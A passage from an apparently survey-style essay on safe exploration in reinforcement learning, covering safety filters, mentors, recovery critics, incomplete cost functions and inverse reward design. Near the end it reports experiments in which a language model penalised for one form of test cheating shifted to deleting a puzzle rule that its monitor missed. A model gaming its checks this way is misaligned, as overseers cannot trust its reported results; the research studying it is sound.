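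One response is to train the policy with the filter in the loop, so that it learns what its proposed actions lead to after filtering. The policy can then discover that turning earns more reward than standing still, which earns none. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training this way loses no reward in the long run if the filter is perfect. A perfect filter changes an action only if that action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which safety can be maintained forever.

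With a perfect filter, the best achievable reward is the same as in the original problem with a strict ban on failures. The filter leaves any policy that is always safe unchanged, so the agent can still use that policy. It turns any other policy into a safe one, which can't earn more than the best safe policy. As with shields, standard learning algorithms still converge, because the agent can treat the filter as part of its environment.

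The objection and the reply concern different filters. A perfect filter already allows everything that is safe, so the agent has no safe set to expand. The filter of a robot still learning its dynamics allows less and may exclude the best policy. Training with the filter in the loop then finds the best policy that the filter allows, which can be much worse. The theorem also assumes a fixed reward and doesn't bound how long learning takes, so it doesn't show that an agent with a fading novelty bonus will explore efficiently.

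Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car, with five runs per task. Both filters use a fallback policy and a safety estimate trained in a simulator. The first relies on the estimate alone. The second simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car then comes to a safe stop. Agents with the second filter had no violations in either task, while those with the first had some, but fewer than the unfiltered agents. Final rewards with both filters matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered agents, and in a task that rewarded fast circling close to the walls, the agent with the second filter also learned faster. These results support training with the filter active when a good simulator is available, but such a simulator removes much of the uncertainty that makes exploration dangerous.

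*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compared ways of including the filter in training, both in simulation and on a small real drone. The study found that training with the filter improves performance over adding it only afterwards, because the policy learns to account for the corrections. A policy trained without the filter may keep proposing unsafe actions and cause chattering, a jerky motion that occurs when the filter repeatedly overrides the policy.

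The learning algorithm may also need changes. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, show that moving actions into a safe set generally disrupts Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, but that a simple alternative avoids the problem. Methods that follow the gradient of the reward need a correction to keep that gradient unbiased. Some designers make the filter the last layer of the policy network. Action aliasing affects this version too. Raising the first component of the proposed action from 0.5 to 1 doesn't change the executed action, so the gradient in that direction is zero. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* describes an earlier remedy, a penalty proportional to the distance between the proposed and executed actions.

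Removing a filter after training carries the same risk as removing a shield. *CBF-RL* (2025) compares policies trained with a barrier filter, a safety term in the reward, both, or neither. The policy trained with only the filter did well with the filter on but much worse without it. The policy trained with both could still reach its goal after the filter was removed.

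## Learning what is unsafe without first causing harm

A robot can't safely learn by itself what breaks vases, because trial and error reveals a danger only after something has gone wrong. The initial information for a shield or filter therefore has to come from elsewhere.

Engineers often hard-code what an agent should avoid. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that this can often be enough for real projects, but is unlikely to cover every failure once agents become more autonomous and work in complex settings. An agent can instead learn what is unsafe from practice in a place where harm is tolerable, from records of earlier failures, or from people who answer its questions or step in.

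### Two unmarked doors

Suppose a robot has to go through one of two unmarked doors. In world A, the left door leads to a workshop where the robot earns reward forever, and the right door leads to a stairwell where it falls and never works again. In world B, the doors are the other way round. The robot sees the same thing in both worlds before it chooses, so it goes left with the same probability $p$ in both. It falls with probability $1-p$ in world A and $p$ in world B, and

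$$\max(p,\,1-p) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

No algorithm can guarantee the robot better than a 50% chance of choosing the safe door. A novelty bonus doesn't help, because both doors are equally new. If the robot could wait outside, it would stay safe but never earn the reward in the workshop.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and sorts earlier guarantees by how they avoid it. Most assume that the agent can recover from any error, for instance because it is reset after each episode. Some compare the agent only with the best behaviour from wherever it has ended up, so a robot at the bottom of the stairwell counts as successful if its actions there make no difference. Others give the agent knowledge in advance. OptPess-LP, for example, needs a safe prior policy as well as resets. Still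 others let the agent ask for help.

Exploring less and less often does not remove the danger. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that are guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible from their current position, in any environment with computable probabilities. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. They prove that, unless the environment offers nearly maximal reward forever, any given event will either happen or eventually move out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so limited that it can no longer destroy itself.

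Exploration is dangerous even when it is rare. Suppose an agent explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, and each exploratory action has a 10% chance of destroying it. Its chance of survival is about 24% after a million steps and 6% after a trillion, and it keeps falling towards zero.

### Asking a mentor

A mentor is a supervisor who, when asked, shows the agent what to do in its current state. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls to zero as the number of steps grows, disaster becomes almost certain in the worst case. This holds even if the mentor could always avoid disaster.

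The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the wrong action has a risk of at most 0.005%, or 0.0025% on average. An agent that has asked for help in only 100 sections has to guess in the others, and half its guesses are wrong. Its chance of getting through all million steps is about four in a million.

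The agent can do much better if similar situations call for similar actions. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the chance of avoiding disaster after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi_m$ be the mentor's policy. The assumption is

$$\big|\mu(s,\pi_m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi_m(s'))\big| \le L\,\|s-s'\|,$$

so copying what the mentor did in a nearby state $s'$ is almost as safe as asking again. The agent learns to predict the mentor's actions. It follows its prediction only if the mentor has already chosen the same action in a nearby state, and otherwise it asks. The learning keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check keeps each one small.

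If the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, the added risk of disaster and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question both go to zero as the planned number of steps grows. Later work by Plaut and colleagues extends this result from avoiding disaster to earning reward, with no resets and infinitely many states.

The number of questions can still be large. For $T$ steps and states described by $n$ numbers, the bound grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring other factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions if $n$ is 1 and about 530,000 if $n$ is 10. The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may be almost as careless.

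### A guide trained in a controlled setting

Engineers can also let an agent make its mistakes in a simulator or another controlled setting first. In their work on guided safe exploration, Yang and colleagues train a policy called the guide in such a setting, using the movement bonus and the safety cost but no task reward. A second policy, the student, then learns the real task with the guide's help. The movement bonus applies only during the guide's training, when violations are tolerable.

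The guide helps in two ways. First, the student's reward includes a term for imitating it,

$$\lambda\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{guide}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(a|s)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the student's current safety multiplier. Suppose the student chooses an action half the time that the guide would choose 1% of the time. With a multiplier of 2, this term lowers the reward by 7.8 each time the student takes that action. Once the student behaves safely and the multiplier has fallen to 0.1, the reduction is only 0.4, and the student can depart from the guide to do its task.

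Second, the guide can take over from the student for the rest of the episode as soon as the student incurs a cost. This allows the student one costly step per episode. If the guide incurs an average cost of 0.5 after taking over, an episode with a handover has a total cost of about 1.5. That is within a budget of 2, but the student's costly step would already have violated a ban on all breakages.

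Yang and colleagues tested the method on three Safety Gym tasks, with ten runs each. The hardest task had eight hazards and a vase in new places in every episode. Only this method and EGPO stayed safe throughout training on the real tasks, but EGPO had access to an expert policy for the task itself. When the student alone collected the data, it exceeded the cost limit early in training. When the guide alone collected it, the robot was safe but the student didn't learn a good safe policy. Continuing to train a pre-trained policy on the new task did not keep it safe.

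The movement bonus made the guide more useful. A guide trained only to act randomly within the cost limit was also safe, but it covered less ground, and its student needed more practice to find a good policy. Exploration can therefore help even if it ends before the real task begins.

These results don't count any costs from the guide's own training. Yang and colleagues also prove that a guide safe in the controlled setting is safe in the real one, but the proof assumes that the same behaviour has the same expected cost in both. This assumption fails if, for example, the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one. SOOPER's guarantee can allow for some differences between simulator and reality.

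### Critics trained on earlier failures

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses records of past violations to train a safety critic and a recovery policy before the task begins. The critic estimates the risk of a future violation, and the recovery policy chooses actions that lower this risk. A separate task policy pursues reward. If the critic's estimate for an action proposed by the task policy is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

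The critic learns from the equation

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if state $s_t$ is a violation and 0 otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma$ affects how early the recovery policy steps in. With $\gamma = 0.8$, a certain collision five steps ahead has a value of 0.33, and one six steps ahead has a value of 0.26. With a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy therefore takes over five steps before the collision.

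Thananjeyan and colleagues collected the records by causing violations on purpose. In the navigation tasks, they started the robot in many different places and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot arm had to lift one block without toppling others, they added random movements near the block. They normally used 20,000 recorded steps for this task, but 1,000 were enough for good performance. Skipping the training on records made the results much worse. Freezing the critic and recovery policy after that training also made them worse, but by less.

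The Recovery RL paper measured performance by dividing the number of successes by the number of violations, after adding 1 to each. Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a real surgical research robot, which used camera images to move within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles, it was three times as high, based on three runs. The ratio counts violations made while learning the task but not those in the records. Leaving these out is mostly fair to the other methods, since all those with a safety critic got the same records, but it means the ratio doesn't measure the total harm.

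In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't avoid it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human supervisor in tasks where recovery is hard to learn.

### A critic that overestimates risk

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, start with less information. Their agent needs only a signal when a failure has happened, though it can also use earlier data. They acknowledge that without such data the agent has to fail a few times, so they aim to keep failures rare.

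Their critic deliberately overestimates risk. In addition to the usual prediction error, its training minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big).$$

This raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data, so an action that the policy is likely to choose but that is rare in the data is rated as more dangerous. OptPess-LP similarly raises its cost estimates where data is scarce, but this method doesn't require visit counts.

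At each step, the agent draws 100 possible actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. Picking the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to understate the risk, so the deliberate overestimate of risk also has to offset this bias. The choice ignores novelty, so an exploration bonus can influence behaviour only by changing which actions the policy proposes.

In five simulated tasks with a failure limit of 3%, the method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, while earning similar or higher rewards. For a four-legged walking robot, every method started with a controller that could already keep the robot standing, which is prior knowledge about safety. With the limit set to zero, quite a few failures still occurred early in training because the critic was inaccurate. The average failure rate fell to the chosen limits only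 after about 500 episodes.

### Transferred caution that blocks safe actions

A critic trained on related tasks can also be too cautious. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) examines an earlier method that rates actions using experience from other tasks in the same domain. The earlier method treats an action as unsafe if its rating is below the average for the current state. Unless all ratings are equal, at least one action is below average, even in an empty room. For example, if turning left, turning right and driving forward are rated 7, 8 and 9, the method treats turning left as unsafe.

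Checking every action for safety can keep an agent from finding a rare reward, so Doan and colleagues check the state first. A neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers and learns to place safe and unsafe states far apart. The agent stores the states that led to safety violations and checks its actions only when its current state is close to a sample of them, so it can explore freely in safe states.

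Doan and colleagues tested this with three runs per method in three small grid worlds, where an agent had to cross lava to reach the only reward. They report that it trained more efficiently and balanced exploration and safety better than the comparison methods. The test of transfer was limited, because two of the three grid worlds were among the four environments used to train the ratings.

Like MICE's memory, the check starts with no stored states, so it offers no protection until the agent has reached unsafe states. It also uses the average distance to the sample, which can hide a nearby hazard. Suppose half the sampled states are next to lava and half are next to a staircase, and the network places the two groups 10 units apart. A robot right beside the lava is then 5 units from the sample on average. This exceeds the limit of 2.5 that Doan and colleagues used, so the check would treat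 the robot's state as safe. Their training method is meant to place all unsafe states close together, but it may not do so for a hazard the agent has never encountered.

### Human labels and human overrides

An agent can learn about accidents without having them, because people can judge behaviour that has never taken place. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that trains a model of the environment on existing recordings and uses it to generate imagined behaviour. A person scores this behaviour, and a neural network learns to predict the scores. ReQueST searches for imagined behaviour whose scores would be most informative.

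*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) tested ReQueST in a 3D world, with human contractors supplying both the safe recordings and the feedback. The resulting agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained with standard reinforcement learning. However, a model trained only on safe recordings has no examples of a vase breaking, so it may mispredict the consequences of a collision. A person can still label a collision generated by the model as unsafe, but only if they can recognise it as a collision.

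A person can also watch the agent and block dangerous actions. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human oversee an agent learning Atari games for about four hours, after which a classifier trained on the human's decisions took over. The classifier prevented every catastrophe when the danger was easy to recognise. In a more complex case, it reduced catastrophes but did not eliminate them, and the agent found situations that the classifier misjudged.

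A count-based bonus could make this handover riskier, though these experiments did not test one. The classifier learns only from places the agent visits while the person is watching, and the bonus would draw the agent to other places after the person stops watching.

### Harm avoided and harm moved

Each source of information has a different cost and exposes different people or things to harm:

| Source | Main cost | Where harm can occur before or during learning | Weakness in unfamiliar places |
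|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Building an accurate model | Only in simulation, until the real task begins | The simulator may lack the hazard |
| Laboratory | Equipment, staff and repairs | In the laboratory | The guide may take over in a state it never practised |
| Records of failures | Collecting or finding the records | In the accidents on record | The critic may rate a new hazard as safe |
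| Labels on imagined behaviour | Recordings and people's time | During recording, if it isn't safe | The model may imagine the wrong outcome |
| Human overrides | Constant attention at first | Wherever the person or classifier misses a danger | The classifier may not recognise a new hazard |
| Mentor | Questions throughout learning | Wherever the mentor makes a mistake | The number of questions may rise sharply |

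Counting only the harm during the final task can make a method look better than it is. Suppose an engineer breaks 50 vases to collect records, and while learning, the robot then breaks 5 instead of 100. A report on the robot's training would show 95 fewer breakages, but the total has fallen by only 45 because the data collection broke 50.

Moving harm elsewhere can still be worthwhile. A robot may be able to learn by breaking cheap vases in a laboratory instead of valuable ones in a museum. If ten robots would each break 100 vases while learning, sharing one robot's records reduces the total from 1,000 breakages to 100. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that the practice needed to train a guide matters less as more tasks share the guide. Practice in a simulator can avoid physical harm, but an error in the simulator can lead to the same accident in every robot that relies on it.

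All these sources are weakest outside their data, where a novelty bonus is highest. One remedy is for the agent to ask for help when it is uncertain instead of exploring alone. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, is more likely to let a mentor choose its actions when it expects to gain more information by exploring. Its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. In a simple environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both its mentor and earlier agents that explored for themselves. The mentor's actions can still cause harm, so this approach requires a mentor who can explore more safely than the agent.

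## Exploration where the cost function is incomplete

A cost budget limits only the harms included in the cost function, so it can't steer a robot away from a hazard that its designer forgot, though a mentor can. If the designer includes vases but forgets a stairwell, driving down the stairs adds nothing to the total cost. The budget may even increase visits to the stairs, because it keeps the robot away from the vases while the exploration reward draws it to whatever else is new.

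### Ten states and one forgotten hazard

Suppose an agent maximises state entropy and can reach ten states equally easily. Three are listed hazards with a cost of 1. The other seven have a cost of 0, but one of them is a hazard that the designer left out. Without a limit, the agent spreads its visits evenly and incurs an expected cost of 0.3 per visit. If the designer limits this to 0.05, the listed hazards share 5% of the visits and the other seven states share 95%. Entropy is highest when the visits are even within each group:

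| Share of visits | No limit | Limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Each listed hazard | 10% | 1.7% |
| Each harmless state | 10% | 13.6% |
| The unlisted hazard | 10% | 13.6% |

With $n$ states, $k$ listed hazards and a limit of $d$ per visit, the share of the unlisted hazard rises from $1/n$ to

$$\frac{1-d}{n-k}$$

whenever the limit is strict enough to change the agent's behaviour. A longer list strengthens the effect. If the designer lists eight of the ten states, the two remaining states get 47.5% of the visits each.

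The limit still reduces total visits to hazards, from 40% to 18.6%. But for every seven visits that it moves away from the listed hazards, one goes to the hazard the designer forgot to list. If a visit there does more than seven times as much damage as a visit to a listed hazard, the limit increases the total damage. This could easily happen if, for example, the listed hazard is a broken vase and the unlisted one is a fall down the stairs.

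Algorithms that reward random actions can have the same problem. *Guardian* (2025) maximises reward and policy entropy over the actions that a fixed safety rule permits. If five actions earn the same reward and the rule blocks one, the probability of each of the others rises from 20% to 25%, even if it has dangers that the rule's author did not consider.

### When the freed visits go elsewhere

The assumptions in the ten-state example can fail. If the stairs are behind the vases, the robot has to pass a listed hazard each time it goes to the stairs. The stairs then get at most 5% of the visits, so the limit protects the robot from both dangers. A task reward can also matter, because a robot with parcels to deliver may spend the freed visits on its usual route, especially once its exploration bonus has faded.

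For a hazard that destroys the robot, the timing of the first visit matters more than the long-run share of visits to it. If each visit in the example is an independent draw, the robot first visits the unlisted hazard on average at the tenth visit without the limit and between the seventh and eighth with it. A robot that explores until it has visited everything will eventually reach the hazard with or without the limit.

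### Tests of the argument

Nobody appears to have tested this redistribution directly with a novelty bonus. A direct test would use a room with both listed and unlisted hazards and four agents, one trained with both the bonus and the cost limit, one with only the bonus, one with only the limit, and one with neither. If the argument is right, adding the limit should increase visits to the unlisted hazards much more when the agent has the bonus than when it doesn't.

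Standard benchmarks don't test this, because their cost functions also define what counts as unsafe. Tomilin and colleagues base their costs on obstacles, speed limits, height limits, forbidden contacts and boundaries. In a task with only a speed limit, a robot that stays under the limit counts as safe whatever else it does.

The closest theory concerns ordinary optimisation rather than exploration. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) considers a robot that maximises a proxy reward omitting some of the things people care about. If the optimisation converges, the robot reduces every omitted thing to its minimum, because it moves resources from those things to the ones the proxy includes. This is a stronger result than the ten-state example, where the unlisted hazard gets only an even share of the freed visits, but it depends on the omitted things competing for resources with the included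 ones.

The closest experiment is in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They trained a language model on arithmetic puzzles in which it had to return both a solution and a test of that solution. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, or by deleting the rule that each number may be used only once. Ward and colleagues penalised only the replaced tests. After this training, the model never replaced the test, but it deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts, up from 1.6% beforehand. Penalties of different sizes gave similar results.

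This shows that penalising one fault during training can shift behaviour towards another that is not penalised. However, the incentive here came from the task reward, because cheating earned full reward. A stairwell missing from the cost function may offer an agent only novelty, which fades with repeated visits.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) found, more encouragingly, that penalties for detected cheating also reduced cheating on other programming tasks, from 38% to 15% on one set of problems and from 14% to 3% on another. The two findings are compatible because *Countdown-Code* measured whether honesty carries over to new tasks, while Ward and colleagues measured whether a model finds the form of cheating that its monitor misses.

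### Missing costs, wrong estimates and missing variables

A designer can leave a hazard out of the cost function entirely, as with the stairs. Its cost is then zero by definition, however much data the agent collects. Each trip down the stairs adds another record with zero cost, so an agent that learns costs from experience becomes more confident that the stairs are safe.

An agent's learned cost model can also be wrong in unfamiliar places, even when the real cost signal covers the hazard. The data do correct this error, but only after some harm. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a cost model for a simulated maze had identified only 20–30% of the hazardous states after 30,000 steps of initial training, and it needed about 500,000 steps to become competent. Rare cost signals make such errors more likely. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves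 Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) trained a driving agent's cost critic on records that marked only the final unsafe moment. The critic predicted almost no cost elsewhere, even when the car was already dangerously close to other vehicles.

Raising the multiplier can't correct for a cost that the cost model fails to predict. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a budget of zero. The safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and the unsafe one has a reward and cost of 1. The cost model has no record of the unsafe event, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. Each real violation raises the multiplier $\lambda$, but the agent still values the unsafe action at $1 - \lambda\times 0 = 1$, so it keeps choosing that action until the cost model improves.

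The third gap affects shields. A shield groups many real situations into one state of its model, and this grouping can leave out a variable that affects safety. Suppose the model tracks a robot's position and speed but not whether the floor is wet. It may permit a speed at which the robot can stop on a dry floor but not on a wet one. The proof in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers environments with unknown probabilities, assumes that the grouping is a true abstraction of the environment. Wider margins on the probabilities don't make up for a missing variable. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about learned models: two histories can look equivalent for predicting reward but differ in information the agent needs to choose a safe action.

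A novelty bonus can make the missing variable matter more. If the bonus is based on camera images, it rewards the robot for approaching a wet floor because the puddles look new. The shield's only inputs are position and speed, and both have familiar values.

### Why novelty finds the errors in a cost model

As *SHAPO* (2026) notes, an agent's predictions are unreliable in the unfamiliar states it visits early in training, and a novelty bonus makes it visit more of them. The cost limit keeps the agent out of states with a high predicted cost, so the unfamiliar states it does enter are either safe or dangerous in ways the model has missed.

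Suppose 20 of every 100 places are hazardous and the model never raises a false alarm. In a familiar area, it finds 19 of the 20 hazards, which leaves 81 places marked safe, one of which (about 1%) is hazardous. In an unfamiliar area, it finds only 5, in line with the maze result, which leaves 95 places marked safe, 15 of which (about 16%) are hazardous. The bonus sends the robot from the familiar area to the unfamiliar one, which makes a hazardous visit about 13 times as likely.

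Tests with a cautious agent can miss this. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) checked a critic against the actions that trained policies took and found that it classified a non-negligible share of unsafe actions as safe. On two tasks, the policies never violated the limit, so this share was undefined.

### Adding uncertainty to the cost

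One remedy is to treat unfamiliar states as costly. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* does this by adding the cost model's uncertainty to the predicted cost, which extends its safety guarantee to unknown cost functions. This addresses wrong estimates if the uncertainty is calibrated, but it only delays visits to a hazard the designer left out of the cost function. After a few visits with zero observed cost, the uncertainty disappears, and the added cost disappears with it. The memory that Gao and colleagues use to raise cost estimates has a similar limit, since it stores only states where the agent incurred a cost the designer specified.

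The surcharge can also cancel the exploration bonus, as in the earlier calculation with margins of error. If the bonus has weight $\beta$ and the surcharge has weight $\kappa$, each unit of novelty adds $\beta$ to the value of a visit and, with a multiplier of $\lambda$, takes away $\lambda\kappa$. The two cancel when

$$\lambda = \frac{\beta}{\kappa}.$$

Above this break-even point, the agent avoids new places. With $\beta = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$, a unit of novelty is worth 1 when the multiplier is 1, 0 when it is 2, and −1 when it is 3. The multiplier rises automatically whenever the agent exceeds its budget, so a few accidents can make an agent that was exploring start to avoid new places. Lowering $\beta$ during training without lowering $\kappa$ can have the same effect.

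If the surcharge fades faster than the bonus, the break-even point depends on the number of visits $N$. Take a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N+1}$ and a surcharge of $\kappa/(N+1)$. The place becomes attractive only when

$$\sqrt{N+1} > \frac{\lambda\kappa}{\beta}.$$

With $\lambda\kappa = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, novelty gives the robot an incentive to go there only after at least nine earlier visits. Novelty can't motivate those earlier visits, so the data has to come from another source.

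A surcharge that counts toward a strict limit can rule out exploration altogether. In the ten-state example, if every state is unfamiliar and has a surcharge of 0.1, no policy can meet the limit of 0.05. Suppose instead that three of the seven zero-cost states are familiar, and the other four, including the unlisted hazard, have a surcharge of 0.5. The agent can make at most 10% of its visits to those four, or 2.5% to each if it divides them evenly. This is much lower than 13.6% for the hazard, but the agent also makes only 2.5% of its visits to each of the three harmless states.

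The agent also can't assign an extra safety cost to a state it doesn't know exists. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) models an agent whose actions can take it to states that its value estimates don't cover.

### Golden handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) take this caution further and leave exploration to mentors. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it also considers a reward of $-L$ possible, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, trying something new could, in its view, improve its rewards only slightly but might bring $-L$.

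Suppose the agent believes with probability $q$ that it will receive $-L$ from now on. The value it expects is then at most

$$1 - (L+1)\,q,$$

and it hands control to a mentor when its estimate falls to −1 or lower. With $L = 999$, a probability of 0.2% is enough. The agent also lets a mentor take over at random times, with a probability of $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, or 1% at the millionth step. In the long run it performs at least nearly as well as its best mentor almost all of the time.

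The safety theorem covers hazards that nobody has listed. If $L$ is large enough and a short computer program could recognise an event, the agent's own policy never causes that event before a mentor has. Each additional bit in the shortest such program doubles the required $L$.

The agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it also avoids harmless actions that no mentor has tried, including any that need more skill than the mentors have. Nobody can run the agent as defined, because its predictions average over every possible program. The result is therefore a proof about an ideal agent, without experiments.

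### A penalty for side effects

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) notes that designers usually respond to side effects by correcting the reward one fault at a time. It proposes an automatically generated extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. A robot that might later have to carry a vase then has a reason not to break it, even if no one specified a penalty for breaking vases.

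*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) instead penalises an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to earn other, automatically generated rewards, compared with doing nothing. If the penalty is too large from the start, the agent learns to do nothing, so the penalty's weight rises gradually, by default from 0.001 to 0.1. For an agent with a novelty bonus, this schedule would give the least protection early in training, when the bonus is strongest.

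### Inverse reward design

An agent can also treat the designer's list as evidence of what the designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that will cross dirt and grass. She forgets about lava, so a robot that optimizes her reward function as written may drive straight through any lava it encounters.

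In inverse reward design, the robot assumes only that her function led to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. Let $w$ be a list of possible true weights, one for each type of terrain, and let $\tilde\phi$ be the average amount of each terrain that the robot crosses when it follows her function in that environment. The probability of the weights is

$$P(w \mid \text{her function}) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{\rho\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

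where $\rho$ expresses how good she is at designing rewards, $P(w)$ is the robot's initial belief, and $Z(w)$ adjusts for how well other reward functions would have done. Her environment had no lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero and the weight on lava drops out of the formula. Her function tells the robot nothing about lava, even if it contains an explicit zero for it.

The robot then plans for the worst plausible weights. Suppose the weight on a square of lava could be −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability. A robot that plans with the average, 0, takes the direct route over the lava, while one that plans with −10 takes a detour. A novelty bonus of more than 10 for the first square of lava would remove the reason for the detour, so the designer has to keep the bonus below the plausible harm.

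Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps in which 5% of the squares were lava. Their robot avoided the lava even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. It did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target and the engineer's function used only those labels. In that case, the robot had to find weights on the 50 numbers that matched behaviour planned from the labels, and estimate the uncertainty in those weights.

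The method needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. The experiments used small maps and rewards that were simple weighted sums. The robot also avoids good surprises. It would avoid a pot of gold that the engineer forgot to mention just as it avoids lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important.

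### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Experts often follow rules that they never write down. Inverse constrained learning infers these rules from places where an expert gives up reward for no visible reason. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is known and look for the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely. They start with no constraints and repeatedly add the one that raises the likelihood most.

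Suppose two routes earn the same reward, and an expert takes the left one ten times in a row. If both routes were allowed and the expert chose at random, this would happen with probability 1 in 1,024. If the right route were forbidden, the probability would be close to 1. The demonstrations are therefore strong evidence of a constraint on the right route.

The procedure learns almost nothing about places that the expert had no reason to enter. Suppose a third route leads past the stairs and earns 10 less reward. Under the standard assumption that an expert chooses a route with probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$, the expert would almost never take this route even if it were allowed, so forbidding it raises the likelihood of the ten demonstrations by only 0.05%. A novelty bonus, however, sends the robot to the places that an expert pursuing the task would not visit.

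Other versions of the method train a classifier to separate the states that the learner visits from those that the expert visits. If the learner also had a novelty bonus, the classifier could learn to treat every state the expert didn't visit as unsafe. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* lets the user choose between the two errors by setting a confidence level. The method then returns a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that level of confidence, or reports that it needs more demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still calls uncertainty outside the demonstrations a critical problem.

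*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses where each demonstration starts and ends to get better evidence about the constraints. For example, asking an expert to drive from one side of the stairwell to the other would reveal a constraint that ordinary deliveries never show.

### Asking about new places

A designer can also use novelty to choose which behaviour a person evaluates. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) shows an evaluator the agent's most novel behaviour and learns the cost function from the feedback. This worked better than choosing behaviour at random or by the cost model's uncertainty. The evaluator sees recordings after the agent has acted, so the first visit to a hazard is still unprotected.

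ReQueST avoids that first visit by collecting feedback on imagined behaviour. In a simple navigation task, it learned to recognise all the unsafe states without visiting any of them. The comparison methods could collect feedback only on states they had visited. They tended to avoid unsafe states during training, so they didn't learn to recognise them and often crashed later.

A few human labels can be enough when the hazards are simple. *COLLIE* (2026) guides skill discovery, in which an agent learns varied behaviours without a task reward, and matched people's intentions with only 10 or 20 labelled states. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang and Moerland, 2025) replaces the person with a large pretrained model that scores each state, and uses the scores to adjust the exploration reward. A simulated cheetah trained this way learned to avoid hazardous areas and to run without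 flipping over, where it would otherwise have learned to roll in every direction. The adjusted reward discourages the agent from exploring bad states but still encourages it to explore other new ones.

These methods rely on whoever gives the answers, rather than the designer, to identify hazards. Someone watching a recording can recognise a stairwell that the designer forgot, but not a hot surface that looks the same as a cold one.

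## Exploration bonuses and safety constraints in large models

Yang and Moerland use a large pretrained model to judge an agent's behaviour, but such a model can also be the agent. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token is an action and the text so far is the state. A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands for a robot. Researchers have trained language models with exploration bonuses, and both kinds of model with cost constraints, but in separate projects.

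### A bonus for surprising answers

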